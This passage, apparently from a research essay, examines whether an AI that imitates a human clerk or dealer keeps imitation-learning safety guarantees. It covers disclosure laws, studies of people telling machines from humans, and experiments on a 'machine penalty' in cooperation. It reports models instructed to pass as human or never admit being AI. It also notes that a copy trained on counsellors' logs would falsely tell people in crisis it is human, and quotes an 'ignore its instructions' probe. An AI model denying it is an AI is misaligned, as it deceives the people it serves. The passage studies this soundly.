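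Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, study games where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so exploitation does real harm. For any method that learns only from fixed records, they construct a game in which it fails, even with unlimited records and full knowledge of the rules. In that game, the players could gain at least 1/(1 − γ) on average by exploiting each other's copies, where each step's payoff counts γ times as much as the one before. If γ is 0.99, this bound is 100, which equals the discounted total of a payoff of 1 at every step for ever.

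They also show that a game is safer when the demonstrator's records cover what an opponent might do. To measure this, they take the opponent's best strategy against the copy and work out how often each situation would arise if the opponent used that strategy against the demonstrator. They then divide that by how often the situation arose in the demonstrator's actual games. A larger ratio means worse coverage, and the bound on exploitation grows in proportion to the largest one. If one buyer in a thousand had opened at £20 with the dealer, and every buyer would do so with the program, the ratio for that opening would be 1,000. Because the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of records, offsetting a ratio 1,000 times larger takes a million times as many records. If nobody had ever tried £20, the ratio would be infinite and no number of records would be enough.

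Freihaut and colleagues study a learner that copies both players, but their proof bounds the error for each player separately. The same reasoning therefore applies to one program facing real opponents, provided the demonstrator played an equilibrium strategy.

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, look for conditions under which good imitation does limit exploitation. If the demonstrations cover every possible situation, an exact match is enough, but a match with small errors may not be. They construct a game in which the copy errs only in a situation the demonstrators rarely reach, yet the other player's best response changes completely.

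The guarantee survives if each player has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, and the demonstrators used those strategies. With n players and an average imitation error of ε, nobody can then gain more than 2nε/(1 − γ)² by deviating from the copies. For two players, an error of 0.001 and a γ of 0.9, this limit is 0.4, while the largest possible gain is 20. Buyers would be close to this case if the dealer's program could only post a fixed price. They would do best to buy whenever the bicycle was worth more to them than the price, and could gain nothing by studying the program's habits. In other games, the bound has an extra term for how much the best responses can change when the copies err slightly. If a tiny error can change them completely, the bound for the same numbers rises to about 200, which is more than anyone could gain anyway.

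### How compounding error differs

A copy's own mistakes can also take it off the demonstrated path, which is the problem behind Ross and Bagnell's T²ε bound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that in the worst cases the errors grow as fast as the bound allows.

Ross and colleagues also show when the damage is smaller. Suppose a wrong action does at most u of damage if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the copy errs at a rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra damage over T steps is at most uTε. With twenty replies, one error per thousand and a u of 2, this limit is 0.04, compared with 0.4 under the T² bound. They propose a method called DAgger to achieve a low error rate in those situations, in which the copy acts, the demonstrator marks what she would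 have done at each point, and the developer retrains the copy on all the answers collected so far.

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that learning from fixed records works better than the T² bound suggests. They train the copy with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it heavily for giving a low probability to what the demonstrator actually did. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and the copy uses one shared set of parameters for all steps, the bound on how far the copy's payoff falls below the demonstrator's grows only in proportion to T. If the total payoff also has a fixed range, the bound does not grow with T at all. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy did no worse relative to the demonstrator on longer tasks.

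These results assume that the set of policies the copy can learn includes the demonstrator's. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes later work in which errors compound again when the demonstrator's policy is outside that set. Foster and colleagues also assume that the environment stays the same after training. As *Learning When to Stop* points out, if the new situations do not overlap with the recorded ones, even infinite data cannot determine what the demonstrator would do in them.

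A strategic buyer can create a situation missing from the records even when the program has made no mistake. In the bicycle example, the program answers every recorded offer correctly, but the buyer creates such a situation with his first message. Practice during training doesn't solve this on its own either. Tang and colleagues examined a method in which the learner sees the results of its own play during training, which is enough to stop ordinary errors from compounding. Its worst-case regret gap still grew in proportion to 1/β, where β is a lower limit on how often each situation occurs in the demonstrations. Their own algorithms, MALICE and BLADES, avoid this factor by training on the situations that departures would lead to. Practice would help the dealer's program here only if someone opened at £20 during it and the dealer said how she would reply.

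### Learning from data that the machine has changed

The dealer might plan to fix such problems by retraining the program as new sales come in, but the program will already have influenced those sales. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. In the paper's example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

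D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model θ. The *performative risk* of θ is its average loss on D(θ). A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. A model θ is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average loss on D(θ), so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged.

A simple example shows that these can differ. Suppose a coin's chance of heads depends on a feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and on the prediction. The model predicts a chance of ½ + θX, and the true chance is ½ + 0.2X + 0.2θX. A developer who ignored the feedback would choose θ = 0.2. Using that model raises the true coefficient on X to 0.24. Retraining raises it again, and with repeated retraining both θ and the true coefficient settle at 0.25. But the model with the lowest average squared error, counting its effect on the coin, has a θ of about 0.33.

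Retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond mildly enough to changes in the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously also converges to stability. But convergence doesn't guarantee a good model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where methods that search for stable models end up at the one with the highest performative risk.

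The bicycle program shows how this could happen with imitation. Once buyers have heard how it bargains, its sales log fills with opening offers of £20 and sales at £60. If the dealer retrains it on that log, the new version fits the data perfectly and still sells bicycles too cheaply, and retraining it again doesn't correct the problem.

She might instead judge the program by how much better another rule would have done on the same log. Online learning theory calls this shortfall *regret*. Here it means the profit the learner itself missed, whereas Tang and colleagues use the word for what others can gain. Suppose that 100 buyers opened at £20 and the program lost £1,000. If it had walked away from those same 100 offers, it would have lost nothing, so its regret is £1,000. But if it had walked away from low offers from the beginning, buyers would have kept opening at £60 and it would have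 made £1,000, so the bad rule really cost £2,000.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, call this larger figure *policy regret*, because it allows for how opponents would have reacted to a different course of action. They warn that an algorithm can achieve low ordinary regret by provoking opponents until every alternative looks equally bad. They also prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent with unlimited memory, since an opponent might base all later losses on the learner's first action, which the learner could never undo. If opponents remember only a limited number of recent actions, the learner can repeat each action for longer than that and see its real effect. With a fixed set of actions, policy regret over T rounds then grows only with T^(2/3), so the average per round falls towards zero. A program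 that becomes known on a cyclists' forum as easy to exploit may face the harder case, in which opponents' memory has no fixed limit.

To predict how buyers will adapt, the dealer would need to know what they want, and she may not be able to learn that from her own sales. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, model a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it. They prove that watching a follower respond to a single fixed policy can leave the leader unable to choose a good new one, even after infinitely many observations. If the leader deliberately varies its policy, its expected shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many. The dealer has always settled at £80, so her records would look the same whether her buyers would have walked out at £81 or paid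 £90. She can find out only by asking some of them for more.

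## Establishing who will know that a machine is acting

A label changes how customers respond only if it changes who they think is writing to them. Some customers won't read the label, others will work out that a machine is writing without one, and a few will mistake the human clerk for a machine. How much responses change therefore depends on how many customers hold each belief, which an assessor can estimate separately from how much the belief affects their responses.

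Let m be the share of customers who believe they are dealing with a machine when the program is acting, and h the share who believe it when the clerk is acting. Let d be the total variation distance between the responses of people who believe they face a machine and those of people who believe they face a person, after the same history and the same reply. If belief is the only difference between the two cases, then

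r = |m − h| × d

because both sets of responses mix the same two ingredients in different proportions. Suppose d is 0.02, a notice brings m to 0.90, and 5% of customers suspect the clerk. Then r is 0.017, and over fifty steps the response term in the bound comes to 0.85. Without the notice, if only 10% of customers saw through the program, r would be 0.001 and the term would be 0.05. That is still ten times the clerk's fraud rate.

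Customers can find out in three ways. The shop may tell them because the law requires it, they may notice for themselves, or they may ask and get a truthful answer.

### What the law requires

The broadest disclosure law is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI. It also requires machine-readable marks on generated content, which a customer in a conversation usually can't read. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December to add these marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

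This duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under their own name. A shop that builds its own email program is a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts, people must learn that they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction with it. One prominent notice is usually enough, but in riskier settings, such as complaints handling, the provider will probably have to repeat it. A line in the terms and conditions doesn't count by itself. Nor does a vague word such as "assistant", so the shop's "automated assistant" label might not be clear enough.

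No notice is required if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with a machine, or if the law authorises the system for detecting or investigating crime. The Commission wants to limit the first exemption to cases with "almost no doubt left", such as a code-review chatbot that only professional developers can use. A public helpdesk chatbot doesn't qualify. This exemption should make little difference to m, because the people it covers already know they are dealing with a machine. The crime exemption matters more, because an AI undercover agent can lawfully deal with people who don't know it is a machine.

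The guidelines create a difficulty for the imitator in the theorems, which leaves some replies to the clerk. When a service mixes human and machine replies, the Commission requires disclosure for the machine's replies. If the shop labels only those, every customer can work out the query record from the labels, and the environment is unfair in the sense of Definition 11. A notice covering the whole conversation would avoid this, but it has to be more specific than "Services on this website use AI", which the Commission considers too general.

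The shop could avoid the notice by having the clerk properly review each of the program's drafts and send it herself, because customers would then be dealing with her, both legally and in their own minds. It would not be enough for her to be able to step in. But if she reviewed and sent every draft, the program would no longer be acting in her place, and the shop would save much less of her time.

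The bicycle dealer's program counts as an agent because it negotiates, so it has to disclose that it is artificial and who it is acting for. This duty does not apply if the program negotiates only with buyers' own software and its messages aren't meant to reach a person.

California's bot law, SB 1001 of 2018, is much narrower. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids people to use a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if they intend to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law probably doesn't cover a program that only settles refunds. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable, and the section sets no penalty of its own. A bill to amend the law, *CA AB410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

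Other legislatures require disclosure in different circumstances. Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires a business to answer truthfully when a consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with an AI. In high-risk interactions, members of licensed professions must disclose the use of AI without being asked. Fines can reach $2,500 per violation. Maine's 2025 law requires a notice if a chatbot might mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, and treats a breach as an unfair trade practice.

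California and New York have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which keep up something like a friendship with the user. New York's law requires a notice that the chatbot is not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues, and sets penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's SB 243 requires a notice if a reasonable person would be misled, and reminders every three hours for users whom the operator knows to be minors. It lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Both laws exclude bots that only do customer service.

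South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a service runs on generative AI. Fines can reach 30 million won, though the government promised a grace period of at least a year. China's labelling rules of September 2025 require visible labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video, so they apply more to the content than to the conversation.

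The same program could therefore deal with a customer in Paris who has read a notice and a customer in California who hasn't, so an assessor can't use one value of m for both.

### How often people can tell

Without a notice, people have to judge from the conversation whether they are dealing with a machine. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had 284 people play 1,023 games in which an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games when the researchers had instructed it to play a shy young person who used internet slang, and in 36% when it had little more than an instruction to seem human. They chose ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%. In a later study with 205 people and games fixed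 at fifteen minutes, interrogators chose GPT-5 in 59% of its games when it played the same character.

A rate above 50% means that interrogators did worse than chance, because they more often took the real person for the machine. They also knew that one of the two was a machine, and their only task was to find it. A customer with a broken cup is likely to be less alert. However, the models had instructions to pass as human, which a shop in the EU could not lawfully give its program.

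The character made a large difference, but an imitator of the clerk can't choose its character because it has to write as her. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested a copy of a specific person, using a program built from ten years of an author's private messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with the program and the author together, and picked out the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, the true rate could be anywhere between about 43% and 82%. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe earlier work in which copies were far better at fooling strangers than acquaintances. The clerk's regular correspondents know how she writes, so they may be the ones who notice an imitator.

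On the telephone, a program's voice can reveal that it is a machine. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, played short recorded conversations to 397 people and collected 2,968 judgements. Listeners judged nine speech systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time. They judged real speakers to be human only 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems date from 2025, and the listeners were not taking part in the conversations, so these rates are a poor guide to what callers would notice now.

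It is unclear whether the public will get better at telling machines from people. In the speech study, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Jones and Bergen found that knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use had no consistent effect on accuracy. Interrogators in their games were most accurate when they typed nonsense or told the other party to ignore its instructions, but few of them tried.

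Guesses based only on the wording raise m and h together, so a high detection rate doesn't by itself weaken the guarantee. The gap between m and h widens only when the machine gives cues that the clerk doesn't, such as an instant reply.

### When people suspect a person

In most laboratory games, experimenters tell players that a machine may be present. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, studied people who had not been told this. They used a language model to search 75,777 WhatsApp conversations with an Indian crisis helpline, where trained human counsellors wrote the replies without AI help. In 1.5% of conversations, clients voiced a suspicion that they were talking to an AI. The monthly share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Unanswered questions and repetitive, impersonal or slow replies tended to come before the suspicion. Some clients may have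 been suspicious of the helpline's automated opening messages, but the study did not count these cases separately.

These figures leave out clients who suspected an AI and kept quiet. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a rough idea of how many. Its researchers described ambiguous conversations to more than 750 people in 49 countries and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were dealing with an AI. Only 31% of the replies asked directly, and 37% did not probe at all. If helpline clients behaved the same way, the true share who suspected an AI in March 2025 was nearer 4% than 2.6%. It was probably higher still, because the researchers had told participants to find out.

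In a separate survey of 503 British adults, 62.6% recalled having been unsure at some point whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service. This is a share of people over their whole experience, not a share of conversations, so it can't serve as a value for h. But it suggests that a shop's customers arrive aware that they might be dealing with an AI.

As h rises, the clerk's baseline changes. If people lie more readily to machines, customers who mistake her for one will lie more readily to her too. Her fraud rate from 2020, when few customers would have suspected she was a machine, may be lower than the rate she would have today, even if she hasn't changed.

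The earlier argument about responses that people give only to machines changes if people sometimes suspect a human of being a machine. In the *RealityTest* survey, 3.2% of replies tried to exploit a weakness of AI systems, for example by telling the other side to ignore its instructions and supply a pancake recipe. A human clerk will receive a few such messages if some customers suspect she is a machine. If people who believe they are dealing with a machine send these messages equally often to the clerk and the program, the program gets m/h times as many as she does, or 18 times as many when m is 0.90 and h is 0.05. The ratio bound then becomes finite, but with a factor of 18 at each step it is no more useful than before.

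### Whether the system tells the truth when asked

In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue that AI models should disclose that they are AI whenever someone asks directly. A business that builds on a model can omit an on-screen notice, and tools that detect watermarks in generated content help only people who know about them and have access. An honest answer built into the model would be available wherever the model is used, including on phone calls, where there is no screen.

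Models don't yet reliably disclose that they are AIs when asked. *RealityTest* put people's direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instruction about disclosure. The text models disclosed that they were AIs in 8% to 92% of cases, and the speech models in 10% to 57%. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model did (26% compared with 18% for text). When instructed never to admit to being an AI, even the best models disclosed it in only 3% to 27% of cases.

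These rates count only explicit statements of being an AI, so a model that changed the subject scored the same as one that claimed to be human. *RealityTest* is stricter than *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), which also counts a denial of having personal experiences as disclosure. An assessor who compares rates from different tests has to check what each test counted as disclosure.

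For a shop in Europe, the low disclosure rates point to a legal problem. The Commission expects providers to design their systems to disclose what they are whenever someone asks, but a role instruction that a developer wrote for other reasons can lower the disclosure rate. Article 50 has applied for only four months, too short a time to judge compliance by fines. Tests like this one are better early evidence, although they cover models and not the finished products that customers use.

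### Why a truthful answer breaks the copy

If a customer asks the clerk whether she is a person, she says yes, and a faithful copy of her says the same. When helpline clients voiced suspicion that they were talking to an AI, 84% of the counsellors reassured them, with messages like "I assure you; this is not ai!", and 55% of the reassured clients became less suspicious. The other counsellors steered the conversation back to the client's problem, and 52% of their clients pressed on, left or became frustrated. A program trained on these conversations would learn to repeat the counsellors' reassurance, which was true when they gave it but would be a lie when the program gave it to someone in a crisis.

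Developers' own rules, like the law, can forbid this. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi quotes a rule from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models, which must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even while playing another AI persona. If a shop built its program on such a model, the program would copy the clerk except when a customer sincerely wanted to know whether it was an AI.

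The exception is short, but it has a large effect on the proofs. The clerk would say "I am an AI" with probability zero, so as long as the imitator in the theorems retains the true model of her, it will never say this on its own. It might consult the clerk, but she would write that she is a person, which is true of her but false of the program that wrote the previous thirty-nine replies. The shop therefore has to override the imitator. The program then takes an action that the clerk would take with probability zero, so the ratio between the two probabilities is infinite and no bound on it can hold.

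The additive bound does better because it counts only the conversations in which the override happens, where the program and the clerk are certain to act differently. If customers ask in 1.5% of conversations, the rate at which helpline clients voiced suspicion, the override adds at most 0.015 to the difference in the probability of any event, which is three times the clerk's fraud rate of 0.005. If customers asked as often as the interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study, who did so in 19% of games, the override would add at most 0.19.

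The override may also have to cover more than the one question. Gausen and colleagues distinguish questions about identity, such as "Are you a human?", from questions about a role. They would let a system that is playing a character answer yes to "Are you a woman?". But 18% of the replies in the *RealityTest* survey were personal questions, such as "Are you married?", that people used to test for a machine. If the program gives the clerk's true answer, the customer will conclude that a married person is writing to him. The Commission requires disclosure whenever someone is likely to be misled in this way, so the program would probably have to depart from the clerk's answers to these questions too. It would also have to drop unprompted remarks, such as an apology for a late reply because she had been off with flu.

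Her records do not cover what happens next. She has never told a customer that she is an AI, so she has never had to reply to one who then demands a human or asks whether the promised refund still counts. The program's logs will show what customers write at this point, but someone would have to ask her how she would have answered. If the program introduces itself as an AI in its first message, as the EU rules allow, every conversation starts outside her records. A banner from the email system informs customers just as well without changing the program's own words. The problem is then in the customers' responses, and it enters the bound through m.

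### The arguments over mandatory disclosure

The Commission defends the duty by arguing that people need to know where an answer came from to make informed decisions and place the right amount of trust in it. Gausen and colleagues add that when nobody can be sure who is writing, everyone has to stay on guard, and trust in messages and calls declines even between people. Many people also want to know. Of the 1,157 helpline clients who suspected an AI, 250 said they wanted a human, and two preferred an AI.

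Opponents of labels can point out that a label reduces cooperation, as the next section shows, and that this may harm the people the label is supposed to protect. Shah and colleagues cite research in which reviewers who did not know the source rated AI-assisted messages as more empathetic than purely human ones, but people who suspected AI rated messages lower. A client who would have been helped may leave after reading the notice. Gausen and colleagues also acknowledge that reminders spoil role-play that users have chosen.

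Disclosure on request may be the right compromise for companions and games, but it works badly as a general rule because so many people never ask. In the *RealityTest* survey, people were least likely to ask directly in the scenarios involving deception. On dating sites, they may hold back because the question could offend a real match. The rule would therefore protect people least in situations where deceivers have the most to gain.

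Secrecy is also a poor foundation for a safety guarantee. With an unlabelled program, r stays small only while customers mistake the program for a person. One newspaper article could raise m from 0.10 to 0.90 within days. Customers would then be reacting to the deception as well as to the machine, and a trial with an honest label would not have measured their reaction to the deception. An assessor who is offered a guarantee that depends on a low m should work out whether it would still hold if customers found out.

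### Estimating the share who will know

The following procedure gives usable values for m and h without a large study.

1. For each channel and country, write down the notice that people will actually see and when they will see it. List separately anyone who will get no notice, such as a company whose software deals with the program directly.
2. Before launch, build m from its parts. Suppose tests suggest that 80% of customers will take in the notice, that 30% of the rest will guess, and that 10% of those still unaware will ask and get a truthful answer. The share left unaware is 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.90, or 0.126, so m is about 0.87. Test the truthful answers with customers' own wordings and with the program's final instructions in place.
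3. Ask a sample of the clerk's customers, after their conversations have ended, whether they thought they were dealing with a person or a machine. This gives h. Asking earlier would plant the suspicion.
4. After launch, put the same question to the program's customers and replace the estimate of m with the result. If 400 customers answer and 87% say a machine, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Repeat both surveys every few months, since suspicion at the helpline tripled within ten.
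5. Set m to 1 for anyone with a reason to look for weaknesses, because they will test the program until they are sure. Do the same for institutions that have separate rules for machines and check who is acting before they respond.

When h is 0.05, the gap for ordinary customers in the example is 0.82. Most of the response shift that a full label could cause will therefore occur, and its size depends mainly on d, which is how much the belief changes what people do.

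## Measuring the effect of the label on cooperation and bargaining

When a shop replaces its clerk with a program, customers see a different label, and the replies also change a little because the program imitates the clerk imperfectly. If fraud then rises, customers may be lying more readily to a machine, or the program may be missing lies that the clerk would have caught. The shop can't tell these explanations apart from its records, but researchers can do so with an experiment that holds the behaviour fixed and varies only the label.

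### Swapping the label

The full design has four cells, because the actor can be a person or a machine, and the experimenter can present either one as a person or as a machine. Suppose the shop ran all four and counted the frauds per thousand conversations. These figures are invented.

| Who writes the replies | Shown as a person | Shown as a machine |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk | 5 | 12 |
| The program | 6 | 14 |

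The clerk's row shows the effect of the response shift. If she follows the same policy under both labels, the seven extra frauds come entirely from the change in how customers behave. The left-hand column shows the effect of imperfect copying when customers believe they are writing to a person, which is one extra fraud. The shop needs to compare the labelled program with the clerk under her own name, a difference of nine frauds. The label accounts for seven of these, and copying errors account for the other two, which are the only ones the theorems on imitation limit.

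Many experiments only compare a partner people know is human with one they know is a machine. This comparison can show no difference even when the machine label greatly reduces cooperation, because a machine that is unusually good at winning cooperation may offset the label's effect. In their review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) point out that varying the partner's real and reported identities independently separates how well the machine performs from how people react to a partner being artificial.

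In a game of many rounds, holding behaviour fixed means holding the policy fixed. The same policy answers a mean offer differently from a generous one, so the actions soon diverge. Results for a whole game therefore show how the response shift accumulates. First moves and one-shot games come closer to measuring d, the effect of the belief on a single response.

### People behind an AI label

The cleanest test so far is *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), in which people made every decision but some were presented to their opponents as AI.

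Three players divided 12 points. Any two could settle on a split and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. A split became final once its supporters had held it for ten seconds. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and lost value steadily, reaching zero after two minutes. The players could communicate only by proposing and accepting splits on a grid. Each player saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI" but did not know how they themselves were labelled to the others. Groups kept the same members and labels for ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus. The analysis covers 2,234 people from 776 groups.

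In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned £0.725 per round and players labelled as human earned £0.879, a gap of about 18%. Players labelled as AI joined the final agreement in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for the others. When they did join, they received £0.873, compared with £0.996 for players labelled as human. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the gap to these worse terms and 29% to exclusion. The gap appeared even in agreements that all three players accepted.

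The difference began with the opening offers. Players shown as human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.33 points to the "Human" and 2.39 to the "AI". Players shown as AI, who did not know they were labelled that way, also favoured "Humans", offering them 3.23 points and "AIs" 2.58. The overall gap in earnings showed no clear trend over the ten rounds, although players had time to notice that the "AI" opponents bargained like people.

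The earnings gap differed little between instructions that described the AI as an independent agent (£0.160) and those that described it as a delegate bargaining for a human (£0.148). Godazgar and colleagues had expected a smaller gap for delegates. They found little sign of this, though they narrowly failed to rule out the smallest difference they considered meaningful.

In a test of imitation guarantees, a person labeled as an AI is a perfect imitator. The players shown as AI were ordinary participants who were given that label at random. They did not know about the label, so they could not adjust to it. On average they had the same policy as the players shown as human, so the copying error was zero and coverage was complete. The outcomes still differed, which shows experimentally that copying the policy does not guarantee the same events, as the fairness condition in the theorems implies.

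The players shown as AI earned less, but nobody was harmed, so this is not a safety event. The nearest thing to a bad event in this game is ending a round with nothing, which happened to players shown as human in 11.8% of rounds and to players shown as AI in 16.5%, or 1.4 times as often. Even that outcome is bad for the machine's owner but good for the other players. If the worry is a machine that gathers too much money or influence, other people's reluctance to share with it lowers the risk. The experiment shows that outcomes can change even when a machine copies human behavior perfectly, but it doesn't show whether frauds or accidents would become more common.

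The gap was also larger when most of the other players were shown as human (£0.223) than when most were shown as AI (£0.117). Groups in which everyone was shown as AI earned £0.768 per player, only slightly less than the £0.805 in groups shown as all human. A negotiating program might therefore do worse as the only machine in a negotiation than it would once such programs are common.

The study has some limitations. All the participants lived in the United States, and 9.2% said afterwards that they had doubted whether the "AI" players were really AI. If the doubters treated those players as people, the gap among everyone else would be about a tenth larger than reported. Nearly a third of the 3,249 people who joined a group dropped out or failed a check, and Godazgar and colleagues do not report whether the label affected who left.

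### All four cells in one experiment

An earlier experiment, reported in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), tested every combination of actual partner and label. In it, 698 people played at least fifty rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with either another person or a bot running a learning algorithm called S++. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

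| Partner | Told it was a person | Told it was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 170 participants | 180 participants |
| A bot | 160 participants | 188 participants |

Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with people, averaged over both labels. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, an effect researchers call the *machine penalty*. The penalty did not shrink significantly over the fifty rounds. A bot labeled as a person therefore drew more cooperation than a real person, and a bot labeled as a bot drew less, at least until cooperation between people had declined to the same level.

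Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also analyzed the opening rounds separately for each sequence of partner moves. This is very close to the comparison that defines d. The label made no clear difference in round 1. In rounds 2 and 3, participants were less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot than with a supposed person, whatever moves the partner had made. If half of them would cooperate with a supposed bot in round 2, the estimated effect implies that about 62% would cooperate with a supposed person who had made the same move.

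Before the game, the researchers told another 190 participants that people tend to do better if they treat the bot as human, but these participants behaved like those who were not told this.

The label also affected the bots. S++ makes fewer attempts to establish cooperation as its estimate of the payoff it can expect falls. Because people defected more against bots that disclosed what they were, those bots' estimates fell below those of the disguised bots. A program that keeps learning from customers after its launch could drift away from the clerk's behavior in the same way, so a shop needs to stop the program from learning during the trial to isolate the label's effect.

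S++ was designed to do well in repeated games, not to imitate people. The relevant evidence for an imitator therefore comes from the condition in which people played people and from the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues. Both show a penalty for the machine label when the partner is human.

### Exploitation without guilt

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to behave badly, or because they feel less guilty about treating it badly. An assessor needs to know which, because a record of good behavior can correct a wrong expectation but may not make people feel any guiltier.

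*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments designed to separate the two. In one game, the first player can stop, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player, who then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first with nothing. The machine partners chose each option as often as human participants had in the same position, so they too were imitators, though very simple ones.

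Participants expected about the same from both kinds of partner. Among second players, 79% predicted that a human first player would trust them and 83% predicted it of a machine. But once the first player had trusted them, 75% returned the trust of a person and only 34% returned the trust of a machine. In another game, designed so that kindness was the partner's only possible reason to trust them, 43% repaid a person and 22% repaid a machine. Participants who had taken advantage of a machine also reported much less guilt than those who had taken advantage of a person. Karpus and colleagues use the term *algorithm exploitation* to mean that people who expect a partner to cooperate are more willing to take advantage of a machine than of a person.

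This pattern shows that the promise that nobody gains more by misusing the machine than by misusing the person can hold while more people misuse the machine. The machine offered second players the same opportunity as a human partner did, so its regret gap was zero, yet the share who took the opportunity rose from 18 of 73 with a human partner to 51 of 77 with the machine. Customers who had been ashamed to lie to the shop's clerk might likewise lie more to a machine, since in this experiment the shame largely disappeared. Telling participants that the machine's earnings would go to the institution it represented, as a shop machine's would, did not stop them from exploiting it in the trust game.

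*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), tests the case in which an individual bears the loss. ChatGPT made decisions for real participants, who received the resulting payoffs, and 2,905 people played five games with them. When the AI's involvement was disclosed, each player chose separately how to play with a human decision-maker and with an AI one. The table shows results from the games with a yes-or-no choice to cooperate or trust, alongside those of the 2021 experiments.

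| Choice | Experiment | With a person | With a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting a partner who could keep everything | Karpus and colleagues (2021) | 74% | 78% |
| Trusting a partner who could keep everything | Dvorak and colleagues | 74% | 62% |
| Returning that trust | Karpus and colleagues (2021) | 75% | 34% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | Karpus and colleagues (2021) | 49% | 36% |
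| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | Dvorak and colleagues | 56% | 49% |
| Yielding in a game of chicken | Karpus and colleagues (2021) | 69% | 56% |
| Cooperating in a stag hunt | Karpus and colleagues (2021) | 86% | 80% |
| Cooperating in a stag hunt | Dvorak and colleagues | 76% | 70% |

In a stag hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates, so nobody gains by exploiting that partner. The six-point difference in the 2021 stag hunt was not statistically significant, which fits the idea that the penalty depends on having something to gain from exploitation. The second experiment fits this idea less well, because participants were less willing to trust ChatGPT and rated it less trustworthy and less cooperative than people, so pessimism about the machine also played a part. The machines also differed, since Karpus and colleagues described theirs as being developed to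 weigh outcomes as people do, whereas participants in the second experiment were thinking of ChatGPT, a real product, as it stood in early 2023.

When people have only two possible responses, the difference between the two percentages is the total variation distance d for that choice. The example in the previous section used d = 0.02, and most of the differences in the table are several times larger. If d is 0.07 and the gap between m and h is 0.82, then r is about 0.057, and ten such decisions in a row would bring the response term in the bound to 0.57.

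Dvorak and colleagues summarise all the decisions in an index of how much they add to players' payoffs. When chance determined whether a person or ChatGPT decided, the index averaged 0.69 for decisions directed at people and 0.65 for decisions directed at ChatGPT. When the other player had chosen to delegate, the averages were 0.71 and 0.63.

The researchers also tried to make ChatGPT resemble the person it stood in for by giving it that person's answers to seven questions about character, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency. All participants knew about this personalization, but it did not restore the lost payoffs. They doubted that ChatGPT represented the other person adequately, so a more convincing copy might do better. But a shop should not assume that customers will treat its program as they treated the clerk once they learn that it imitates her.

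ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so average payoffs in those games rose when it was involved, even though people treated it worse. An owner who looked only at total payoffs would have wrongly concluded that the label did no harm.

### When people are unsure

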